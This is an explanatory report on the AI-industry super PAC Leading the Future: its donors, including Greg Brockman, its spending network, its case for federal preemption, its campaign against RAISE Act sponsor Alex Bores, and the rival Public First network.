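# Greg Brockman and the Leading the Future super PAC

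## What Leading the Future is, who paid for it and how it works

Greg Brockman is the president and a co-founder of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In September 2025 he and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future (LTF), a US political committee that works to elect candidates who favour light, national rules for AI and to defeat those who want stricter rules.

LTF is a super PAC, which means it may accept contributions of any size and spend unlimited amounts on elections, but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with their campaigns. Super PACs spend mostly on independent expenditures, which are payments for ads or other messages that expressly call for the election or defeat of a named federal candidate and are made without any campaign's or party's involvement. They report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees money in federal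 elections.

A 501(c)(4) nonprofit works under looser rules and can take part in politics without disclosing its donors. According to NOTUS (2026), a Washington news outlet, such a nonprofit can run "issue ads" that name a candidate and judge the candidate's record on AI. If the ads avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", the group only has to submit a yearly tax filing showing the total it raised. LTF's network has both kinds of organisation, so outsiders can trace some of its money to dated entries in public filings but have to rely on the organisers' word for the rest.

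LTF registered with the FEC on 15 August 2025 and announced its launch ten days later. Its first backers were Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a large Silicon Valley venture capital firm; Brockman; the angel investor Ron Conway; Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir; and the AI search company Perplexity. Two political consultants run it, one from each party. Zac Moffatt heads Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, and was a digital director for Mitt Romney's campaign. Josh Vlasto worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo. *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that they planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, and to oppose policies that would "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI, as well as the politicians who back those policies. The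 group says it also supports "sensible guardrails". Its goal beyond the 2026 elections is "enduring infrastructure" that would keep AI leadership a central concern of US politics, according to its website, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025).

### The Fairshake model

LTF's founders had a model to copy in Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent heavily in the 2024 elections. Its largest donors included a16z, and Vlasto was a spokesman. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who want regulation, and spending freely on allies and possible allies in both parties. Most of the effect should come from politicians whom the money is never spent for or against. For example, a legislator with no strong view on crypto might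 see a colleague face a $10 million attack and decide that it is safer to stay silent.

In 2024, Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman, in California's Senate primary, and she lost to Adam Schiff. In Ohio, the crypto industry spent $40 million supporting Bernie Moreno, the Republican who unseated Senator Sherrod Brown, a crypto sceptic. It also spent $10 million each on two Democrats, Elissa Slotkin in Michigan and Ruben Gallego in Arizona (Massoglia 2025, *Money in Politics Roundup*).

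It is hard to say how much the money decided these races. Schiff was a strong opponent, and Donald Trump carried Ohio by about eleven points on the day Brown lost. But the threat works if other politicians believe the money was decisive, and Fairshake's people encouraged that belief. One person familiar with the strategy told the New Yorker, as quoted in Obsolete, that even slight critics could expect the group to end their careers. Politicians also couldn't wait for the money to run out, because by October 2025 Fairshake held $141 million, more than it and its two affiliates had spent in the whole 2024 cycle.

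Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) concludes that AI donors are closely following the crypto model, and LTF's spending fits that pattern. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker built on FEC data, counts $37.6 million in independent expenditures across 50 races, including $18.8 million for Republicans and $10.6 million for Democrats. The network spent nothing against Republicans and the other $8.2 million against one Democrat, Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law.

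Fairshake's approach has an obvious weakness when applied to AI. Fairshake met little resistance because few voters in 2024 had an opinion about crypto regulation. Brad Carson, a former congressman who helped found the rival network Public First, told NOTUS that AI is a technology "everyone has a view on" and that LTF could not count on a complacent public.

### Pledges and receipts

LTF's organisers have announced much larger sums than appear in its filings. At the launch they spoke of $100 million. In January 2026 they said that LTF, its sister super PACs and its nonprofits had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reported that the claim had grown to more than $140 million by April. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), the year-end filing, lists $50,310,579 in receipts for LTF itself from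 its founding to 31 December 2025. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists a total of $75.54 million three months later.

| Sum | Date | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | August 2025 | Launch figure for the network | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| $125 million | January 2026 | The network's claim for late 2025, nonprofits included | NOTUS |
| More than $140 million | April 2026 | The network's claim to date | Axios |
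| $50.3 million | 31 December 2025 | LTF's receipts in its FEC filing | Leading the Future |
| $75.5 million | 31 March 2026 | LTF's receipts in FEC data | Transformer |

The total hardly changed after March. Citation Needed lists $75.1 million in contributions to LTF for the whole cycle (the slightly higher receipts figure includes bank interest). a16z and its founders gave $50 million of that, the Brockmans $25 million and Perplexity $100,000. Conway gave $500,000 and a Lonsdale company gave $250,000 directly to LTF's affiliates.

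The nonprofit side accounts for some of the gap, but probably not all of it. The network said it had $70 million left at the start of 2026, so if the $125 million was money in the bank, it had spent $55 million in about four months. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found a combined $49.6 million in cash in the three super PACs' filings, which means they had spent less than $2 million of that. The nonprofit would have had to spend the other $53 million or so, and the one campaign it is known to have run in 2025 had a budget of $10 million. LTF also received another $25 million from a16z's founders in early 2026, yet the announced total rose from $125 million to only "more than $140 million". The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against the large technology companies, asked at the time whether the new money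 was additional or part of an earlier commitment. The announced totals most likely mixed pledges with money already received.

FEC data can also be confusing because it lists a partnership's gift under both the firm and its partners. In August 2025 a16z gave $25 million, and LTF's filing lists the same money again as $12.5 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, with a note that these lines attribute the firm's gift to its partners. Adding up every line counts the money twice. Campaign Legal Center (2026), in a complaint to the FEC, listed $50 million from the firm on top of $25 million from each founder. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) gave a donor total of $125 million that appears to contain the same error, which is easy to miss because the total happens to match the network's own claim.

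Greg and Anna Brockman each gave LTF $12.5 million on 12 September 2025. Together that was half of what LTF received in 2025 and a third of its receipts by the following March. They had pledged $50 million, as Massoglia wrote in October 2025, but never paid the second half, so the common statement that they gave LTF $50 million is wrong. The number may also persist because it matches their total political giving, which includes a separate $25 million they gave in 2025 to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting President Trump. Massoglia found no earlier giving by the couple near this scale.

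### The case for one national rulebook

LTF wants Congress to pass federal preemption, a national law that overrides state laws on the same matter. It argues that state AI laws differ and conflict, so a company that offers one product across the country faces a "patchwork", and that complying with it slows American companies down. This delay, it says, helps China and harms the economy and national security.

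The first premise has some force, since each state can write its own definitions and reporting rules for the same software. But LTF's conduct has weakened it. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that in mid-2026 LTF endorsed New York's RAISE Act, the safety law whose sponsor it had spent millions to defeat, and its nonprofit endorsed an Illinois safety bill, SB 315. OpenAI had suggested that these two laws and California's SB 53 could set the standard for a federal one, and if they can, they do not conflict very badly.

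How much compliance slows companies depends on which companies a law covers. The RAISE Act places its duties on developers of the most capable models, who can afford lawyers. State rules on discrimination by AI or on chatbots for children can reach much smaller firms, so the complaint that compliance slows companies is more plausible for those rules. The argument about China also holds only if the delay is large enough to matter in a race between countries. Collin McCune, a16z's head of government affairs, warned at the launch that bad policy could mean "ceding the future of AI", but he did not estimate the delay.

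If all three premises hold, they support a good federal standard, which a law that only cancels state rules would not provide. In 2025, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, with the support of a16z and OpenAI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The moratorium would have taken away the states' rules without putting anything comparable in their place. NOTUS calls the industry's phrase "national regulatory framework" a euphemism for blocking state laws. Moffatt and Vlasto answer that they want a substantive framework that creates jobs and protects "the safety of users, families, and communities".

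Critics have a different objection to bills that do contain federal rules. In The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*, the group's spokeswoman Sacha Haworth said that a 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". A floor is a national minimum that states can add protections to, while a ceiling prevents them from going further, however weak the national rule is. Whether LTF's position is reasonable depends a good deal on what the accompanying federal law contains.

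### How the network spends

LTF had made no independent expenditures of its own by June 2026. It passes money to two affiliated super PACs, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones. Each received $5 million on 15 December 2025 and another $5 million on 24 February 2026. By early November, Koltai counted $20 million to each, out of about $52 million that LTF had paid out. Another $3 million went to American Mission Florida, a state committee that supported Byron Donalds for governor. In October 2026 the network added a fourth federal super PAC, Building the Future, to back candidates who favour data centres.

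Separate committees let the same donors appeal to audiences with opposing politics. A Think Big advertisement recommended Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, because he "fought back against MAGA", while an American Mission advertisement praised Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior". Neither advertisement mentioned AI. This is legal, and Koltai found that Public First's super PACs did the same.

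Build American AI, the network's 501(c)(4), tries to influence public opinion. In 2025 it and LTF ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption. LTF's filing lists one donation to the nonprofit that year, of $500,000. NOTUS reported the donation as $5 million, which does not match the filing. If the campaign spent its full budget, most of the money came from donors whom the public cannot identify.

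The nonprofit has also paid influencers. In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that marketing agencies were offering influencers sums such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. She had direct evidence because the campaign had tried to recruit her. She also wrote that the agency hired for the work said it reported directly to Vlasto. The evidence for a second campaign is weaker. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to promote pro-industry articles, but only one of the posts both carried an ad disclosure and named Build American AI.

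In June 2026 the nonprofit, Build American AI, admitted a link to a set of anonymous X accounts, acknowledging that an outside vendor was behind them. Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, traced two of the accounts to the nonprofit: "Doomers are dumb", which mocked people worried about AI, and "John Doomer", which posed as one of them. "John Doomer" posted a picture of an assault rifle in reply to a warning about AI, and boasted of trying to sabotage data centres. The admission doesn't establish who in the network knew what the vendor was posting.

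LTF's connection to Acutus, a news site with no named staff, is less clear. Johnston (2026), in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, ran the site's 94 articles through a detector, which classed 69% as wholly AI-generated and another 28% as partly so. Some articles attacked critics of the AI industry, and a "reporter" who was almost certainly software had asked one such critic for an interview. Johnston's evidence linking the site to LTF was circumstantial. The head of the public relations firm Novus had promoted the site's articles and appeared in one as a source, and Novus lists Moffatt's Targeted Victory as a client. LTF replied that it had not known of the site, that a third-party vendor seemed to have used it "without our knowledge", and that it had dismissed the vendor. LTF thus concedes a connection through a contractor, but it remains an allegation that LTF knowingly paid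 for Acutus.

The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, filed a complaint about vendors in May 2026. Think Big had paid about $6.5 million, 96.8% of its spending, to Lantern Production Consultants LLC. American Mission had paid about $4.1 million, 94.4% of its spending, to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. Both companies were formed in Delaware on 30 October 2025, use mail centres in Nevada as addresses and have no website. The complaint alleges that they are clearing houses that hide the firms making the advertisements. By late October the sum was above $30 million, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). LTF did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment. LTF has a similar arrangement on a small scale. Of the $539,000 it spent on operations in 2025, about $386,000 went to one company, Prusik Partners LLC, for consulting,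 legal fees, travel and other items.

The super PACs reported these payments to the FEC, and the dispute is over whether they also had to report whom the vendors paid in turn. Under a 1983 FEC opinion, a committee need not list its vendor's subcontractors if the vendor is a separate business, negotiates at arm's length and expects to have other clients. The Campaign Legal Center argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge fail this test because neither has any visible client outside the network. It has a decent case on the facts, but the law is less settled. In 2022, three FEC commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint, reasoning that a committee must name the subcontractor only when the vendor is a mere conduit. The Campaign Legal Center was still fighting that dismissal in court when it filed the new complaint.

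## The campaign against Alex Bores, sponsor of New York's AI safety law

Alex Bores is a Democrat who represents part of Manhattan's East Side in the New York State Assembly. He is a former computer engineer who worked at Palantir from 2014 to 2019 and won his Assembly seat in 2022. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, which covers Midtown and the Upper East and Upper West Sides. Jerry Nadler, who had represented the area for more than three decades, was retiring. Democrats outnumber Republicans in the district by more than six to one, so the winner of the primary was almost certain to take the seat.

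Think Big, LTF's Democratic affiliate, spent $8.2 million against Bores, more than it spent on any other candidate. The next largest amount was $1.43 million in support of Jesse Jackson Jr., according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026).

### The RAISE Act as passed and as amended

LTF targeted Bores because he and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applied to the few companies that had trained a "frontier model" and had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train such models. It defined a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million, or a smaller model that learned from a frontier model's outputs at a cost of more than $5 million.

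The bill required developers to write a safety plan before releasing a frontier model, publish it with trade secrets and similar details removed, and send a copy to the state's attorney general and its homeland security division. They also had to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from an AI model committing what would be a serious crime if a human did it.

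Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, a week after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). But she signed on the condition that legislators amend it. In her memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that repealed and replaced the entire original text.

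| | Bill as passed, June 2025 | Law as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Developers of frontier models with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Developer must write, follow and publish one | The same, with a longer list of required contents |
| Dangerous models | Developer may not release a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban; developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments |
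| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

The most important change removed the ban. Under the bill as passed, the attorney general could have gone to court over a release that was too dangerous, even if the company's own plan allowed it. Under the amended law, each company decides which risks are acceptable, and the state can fine it for breaking its own plan, failing to report or misleading the public. The definition of an incident also narrowed. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would have counted if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, but now counts only if someone dies or is hurt as a result.

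According to the New York State Senate's text, the amendments add an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can write further rules, and it charges developers for its costs. Large developers must regularly send it a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Smaller developers of frontier models must also report incidents, but only large developers can be fined for failing to do so.

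The sponsors said in a press release on the day of the signing, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), that the law "increases fines to $3 million dollars" for repeat violations. That is more than the fine in California's AI safety law, SB 53, but a tenth of what their own bill had provided. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, noted that the amended law copies much of SB 53 word for word, and concluded that developers were not yet facing the large extra burden that supporters of federal preemption had predicted.

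### LTF's case against Bores and its advertisements

LTF named Bores as its first target on 17 November 2025, before the governor had acted on the bill. Its leaders said he had pushed "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country's lead in AI, according to a CNBC report carried in Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot* (2025). Vlasto later said Bores wanted to hand oversight of AI to "Albany bureaucrats" to please his "doomer supporters".

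According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, Bores replied that if the industry was afraid of regulators who understood its business, "they are telling on themselves". In NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*, he compared LTF's $100 million to a venture capital investment that could make its donors trillions if they escaped regulation. He also said regulation did not have to slow innovation.

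Think Big's first advertisement, released in December, cost nearly $120,000 and attacked Bores's views on regulating AI. In January 2026, Think Big spent another $326,000 on a different ad. City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) reported that this ad accused him of making hundreds of thousands of dollars at Palantir by "building and selling the tech for ICE", the federal immigration agency, and "powering their deportations".

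In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans supported AI safety even if it slowed development, so an ad attacking Bores for regulating AI might well have helped him. Immigration was a better subject for LTF in a Manhattan Democratic primary, because federal agents had just killed two people in Minneapolis and most of the candidates, including Bores, wanted to abolish ICE.

The claim that Bores built and sold technology for ICE went further than the facts support. Palantir did have a contract with ICE throughout his time there, and he became one of a few people leading its work for the federal government. But he says he never worked on the ICE contract and refused a request to add immigration work to a Justice Department contract he did work on. No published evidence contradicts this.

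Bores's own account of why he left Palantir is slightly oversimplified, however. In 2022 he said that he quit when the company decided to renew its ICE contract without safeguards he had recommended. But City & State's *Alex Bores’ work at Palantir complicates his anti-ICE stance* (2026) found that he left in March 2019, after lining up another job, and that ICE renewed the contract that August. His spokeswoman said that he had expected the renewal. A critic could reasonably have held it against him that he stayed for well over a year after The Intercept reported in 2017 that ICE's deportation arm was using Palantir's software.

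Bores's campaign sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter calling the advertisement "false and defamatory", and also wrote to the television stations. The campaign accused LTF of hypocrisy because Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, was one of the network's backers. Vlasto answered that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, the network's Republican super PAC, and not to Think Big. Think Big's filings are consistent with this, as its only large donors were LTF and Ron Conway. But the two super PACs belong to the same network and have the same leaders, so the defence is technical.

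Some of Bores's supporters also overstated their case. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described the attacks as coming from a super PAC "sponsored by Palantir". Palantir is not among LTF's known donors, though its co-founder Joe Lonsdale is. The post also complained that LTF's attack ads did not mention AI safety, but the one from December did.

Bores made the attacks a theme of his campaign. In November he thanked LTF in WIRED for its "partnership" in drawing attention to AI regulation. His campaign told supporters, in an appeal quoted in the forum post, that LTF had pledged $10 million to defeat him and wanted to "make an example" of him. A week before the primary he published an article in The Nation's *Alex Bores* (2026) section, headlined with the claim that Silicon Valley was spending $10 million against him. That was the amount pledged, but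 actual spending came to about $8.2 million. It isn't clear how much money the attacks helped him raise. He had raised $1.2 million on the first day of his campaign, weeks before LTF named him, so he didn't need the attacks to attract donors.

### The money and the vote

Bores soon had rich allies of his own. Jobs and Democracy PAC, the Democratic arm of the rival Public First network, spent heavily for him, and so did a super PAC funded by Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in the AI company Anthropic. Published estimates of the total differ a lot, mainly because they count different groups and stop at different dates:

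- More than $10 million is the figure in Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*. It covers groups partly funded by Anthropic, six days before the vote. They list a further $3.5 million pledge from Larsen separately.
- About $13 million is the figure for the Public First network alone, in NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*.
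- About $18 million is Politico's count, cited in City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan*, which adds Larsen's super PAC to the Anthropic-linked ones.
- $19 million is the figure in Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, for all the super PACs that favoured AI safety rules.

The $13 million figure is plausible for Public First. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Jobs and Democracy PAC received $3.3 million from its sister super PAC and nearly $10 million from the network's nonprofit in the second quarter. The higher totals better measure the help Bores had, because his voters also saw Larsen's advertisements.

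The third large spender, former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg, had no stake in the dispute over AI. He put $10 million into a super PAC supporting Micah Lasher, an Assembly member from the Upper West Side who had once worked for him. Outside groups spent more than $39 million in all, according to *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat* (Campbell and Wuthmann, 2026). Spending for Bores was about twice what Think Big spent against him, but adding Bloomberg's money to Think Big's makes the two sides roughly equal, at about $18 million each.

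Lasher won the primary on 23 June 2026. With 98% of scanners reporting on election night, he had 39% of the vote and Bores had 35%. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, had 11%, Nina Schwalbe 7% and George Conway, a prominent critic of Trump, 6%. Lasher won the seat in November.

### What decided the race

People who followed the race have offered three explanations: that LTF's attacks made Bores lose, that they turned him from a minor candidate into a serious one, and that Lasher won because of his local support and Bloomberg's money. These are partly compatible, because an advertisement can make a candidate both better known and less liked.

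Two polls from March 2026 conflict. The two AI networks each gave one to Transformer, which published them in *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. By then the LTF network had spent $1.95 million against Bores, and his allies had spent about $600,000 for him.

| Candidate | Public First's poll | LTF's poll | Election night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasher | 19% | 6% | 39% |
| Bores | 20% | 11% | 35% |
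| Schlossberg | 18% | 23% | 11% |
| Conway | 13% | 13% | 6% |

Each network had a reason to publish a poll that made its spending look effective. A poll for Conway's campaign was close to LTF's, with Schlossberg at 25% and Bores at 11%, which gives LTF's figure for Bores some support. But Public First's poll had the two eventual leaders at the top. LTF's had Lasher at 6%, a month after Nadler endorsed him and when he was already the clear favourite in prediction markets.

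Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, argues that the attacks helped Bores. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, he said that Bores had been polling in single digits before LTF got involved, and that the backlash took him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". If Public First's poll was right, this is quite plausible, because Bores had reached 20% when his opponents had outspent his allies three to one. If LTF's poll was right, he had gained very little after nearly $2 million in attacks, and most of his rise came later, when his allies were spending much more.

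Another problem with Calvin's argument is that Lasher rose faster than Bores, although nobody had raised Lasher's profile by attacking him over AI. Lasher gained 20 points between Public First's poll and the election, against 15 for Bores. On LTF's numbers, he gained 33 points, against 24 for Bores. Both men probably gained from undecided voters and from people who gave up on Schlossberg and Conway, and Bores might have won those voters without LTF's attacks. AI was also a low priority for most voters nationally. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm cited by Rogelberg, ranked it 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen faster than any other.

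The attacks may have helped Bores more by bringing in his allies. Public First would probably have supported the sponsor of the RAISE Act anyway, but it's hard to imagine the group spending $13 million on one House primary if LTF had stayed out. If the attacks prompted that spending, they brought in more money for Bores than LTF spent against him.

None of this shows that the attacks failed. Lasher led by about four points, so if the advertisements persuaded even one voter in fifty to switch from Bores to Lasher, they decided the race. An effect that small could easily be real, and no published poll could detect it. The charge about ICE was also well chosen for these voters.

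The simplest explanation is still that Lasher was the stronger local candidate. Nadler, his former boss, endorsed him on 9 February, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)* (2026). Hochul, for whom he had also worked, endorsed him too. Bloomberg's $10 million let him compete with the AI groups on television without taking money from either. This explains why he was the favourite in March, when LTF had spent less than a quarter of its eventual total. But it doesn't explain the final margin, which was so small that Bloomberg's advertisements, Nadler's endorsement or LTF's attacks could each have made the difference.

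Separating these effects would require a series of polls by the same firm starting before November 2025, or a comparison of similar voters who did and did not see the advertisements. Neither is public. Spending on both sides also rose together during the spring, so even a good series of polls might not have separated the effects.

### A victory LTF did not celebrate

NOTUS called the result one of LTF's first victories in a competitive election. It was a victory in the narrow sense that LTF had set out to keep Bores out of Congress and he lost. Common Dreams published a commentary warning that LTF's approach "may be working".

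But the winner, Lasher, held much the same views on AI. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, a step further than anything in Bores's law. In his victory speech he told the two big AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Asked about Bores's defeat, Vlasto said only that LTF would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took the lack of celebration as a sign that LTF knew it had not caused the result. LTF may equally have seen little to gain from boasting about the election of another supporter of AI regulation.

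Transformer reported in June that LTF had endorsed the RAISE Act while its money was still paying for attacks on Bores, the act's sponsor. LTF's position can reasonably be defended, because the law it endorsed was much weaker than the bill it had denounced in November. The law had no ban on releasing dangerous models, its fines were a tenth as large, and it closely matched California's law. Bores was also promising to write further AI rules in Congress, so a group could accept his state law and still not want him in Congress.

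The timing makes this defence less convincing. The sponsors published the main terms of the deal with Hochul on 19 December 2025. LTF spent nearly all of the $8.2 million against Bores after that date, and about three quarters of it after early March. If LTF opposed Bores because his bill was too strict, the deal had removed most of that reason before LTF spent most of the money.

The spending makes more sense as a warning to other politicians, a method LTF took from Fairshake. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg the message was that anyone who leads a push for AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target. It didn't matter much for that purpose that Lasher agreed with Bores. A state legislator could conclude from the race that co-sponsoring an AI safety bill, as Lasher did, is safe, but that writing one may bring millions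 of dollars in attack ads. The legislator would also have noticed that Bores's allies spent about twice as much to defend him.

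## The rival groups and what both sides' money achieved in the 2026 elections

Fairshake met little organised resistance in 2024, but LTF had a rival within months. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded Public First to counter LTF and back candidates of either party who want stronger AI safeguards.

### Public First and its donors

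Like LTF, Public First has a nonprofit and a separate super PAC for each party. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and a third super PAC, Public First PAC, works with both. LTF's largest donors appear in FEC filings because they gave to a super PAC, but most of Public First's money goes to its nonprofit, Public First Action, which doesn't name its donors. At the end of June 2026, Public First's three super PACs held a total of about $2.1 million, according to Axios, compared with $31.5 million in LTF's main super PAC. The nonprofit said it had raised $80 million by then, but outsiders can't check that figure.

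The two networks' stated aims are closer than their advertising suggests. Public First has fought attempts to override state AI laws, but Carson said in CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) that if Washington produced a "comprehensive federal approach", preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order". LTF also says it wants substantive federal rules. The networks disagree mainly about how strong those rules must be before they override state laws.

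Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with OpenAI, is the largest known donor to Public First. It gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026, and Reuters reported a second $20 million gift on 22 July. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups active in AI politics, puts the company's total at $40 million.

An Anthropic spokesman told CNBC that the February gift was for educating the public about AI policy and not for political purposes, and Sledge reports that Anthropic ruled out spending it on elections. This limit is weak in practice, because if Anthropic pays for public education, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. The nonprofit did help pay for Jobs and Democracy PAC's campaign for Alex Bores.

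The limit also doesn't cover personal gifts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million to Public First PAC, nearly a third of what it raised that quarter. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million, so some OpenAI staff were paying to oppose a network that Brockman, their company's president, had funded.

### The pledge to refuse LTF's money

Other opponents tried to make LTF's support embarrassing. The organisers of QuitGPT, a boycott of ChatGPT, started the campaign Bleeding the Future, which asks politicians to pledge to reject LTF. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Representatives Greg Casar of Texas and Pat Ryan of New York, all Democrats, have signed the pledge. Bleeding the Future's *Stop AI From Buying Our Elections* claims a coalition of more than 50 groups, including Indivisible, the Sunrise Movement and End Citizens United.

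Candidates can't literally do what the pledge requires, since LTF gives them no money to refuse and they can't stop it from buying advertisements. But they can disown the help, which makes it less valuable and may discourage LTF from offering it. Someone like Markey gives up little by signing, since LTF was unlikely to support him anyway, but a moderate Democrat in a close race would give up more.

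The campaign describes LTF as the work of "ChatGPT & Palantir", although neither OpenAI nor Palantir is a known donor. It asks candidates to reject only LTF, but one of its endorsers, the youth group Voters of Tomorrow, objects to elections becoming "proxy wars between AI companies". That objection applies to Anthropic's money as much as to Brockman's.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in AI policy. LTF's supporters argue that regulation protects established companies because they can afford to comply and new competitors can't. According to WYSU (2026), a public radio station, Anthropic said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while "vast resources" went to groups opposing regulation. That explains the timing of its donation but doesn't address the argument that regulation protects established companies.

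A better reply is that the rules would bind Anthropic too. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, far above the RAISE Act's threshold of $500 million a year. Small competitors fall below the threshold, so such a law gives Anthropic little protection from them. Anthropic may still gain an advantage over large rivals, because it markets itself as the safety-minded company and would spend less than they would to comply with rules that match its existing practice. That possible advantage is a good reason to read Public First's proposals closely, but it doesn't make them bad policy.

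### Two ways to count success

The simplest measure of a super PAC's success is the share of its candidates who win. A stricter measure includes only competitive races. White's *Election results* counts races rated "Toss-up" or "Lean" as competitive, and treats those rated "Likely" or "Solid" as having a clear favourite.

By the first measure, LTF looked strong in the summer. CNBC reported on 9 July that 25 of its 28 candidates had won their primaries, two had not yet had theirs, and only Jesse Jackson Jr. had lost. LTF's candidates had therefore won 96% of the 26 decided races. But if each of those 26 candidates already had a 95% chance of winning, about 25 would have won even if LTF's advertisements had no effect.

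Not all of LTF's candidates had such good odds, but many were running in safe seats. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that most races in which the crypto and AI groups spent were in safe seats, though a safe seat can still have a hard primary, as New York's 12th district did. White calls the practice "back the winners". A group spreads fairly small sums among likely winners, which earns it goodwill and raises its win rate.

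Fairshake's spokesman claimed wins in 86 of 93 races in 2026, but about half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to losing causes. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counted wins in all 74 races where Fairshake's candidate was the favourite and in 10 of the 18 competitive races.

Public First's win rate is misleading for a different reason. By July it had won 10 of its 11 races, but about $13 million of the roughly $20 million it had spent went toward the race it lost, in which it backed Bores.

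| Network | Win rate | Races in doubt | Most expensive defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 25 of 26 decided primaries by July | No wins in the three competitive general election races that Gage lists | Darline Graham, $4.8 million |
| Public First | 10 of 11 races by July | In November its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost | Alex Bores, about $13 million |
| Fairshake | 86 of 93 races, by its own count | 10 of 18, primaries included | Jon Husted in Ohio, in a race where crypto groups spent $64 million |

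### The general election

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. LTF's network accounted for $37.6 million of this in Citation Needed's data, so the other groups, most of which wanted stricter rules, spent slightly more. Gage, using a different count, finds a wider gap, with $27.9 million from LTF's side and $44.4 million from its opponents. LTF reported far more money in its public filings than its rivals did, but the rivals spent more on candidates.

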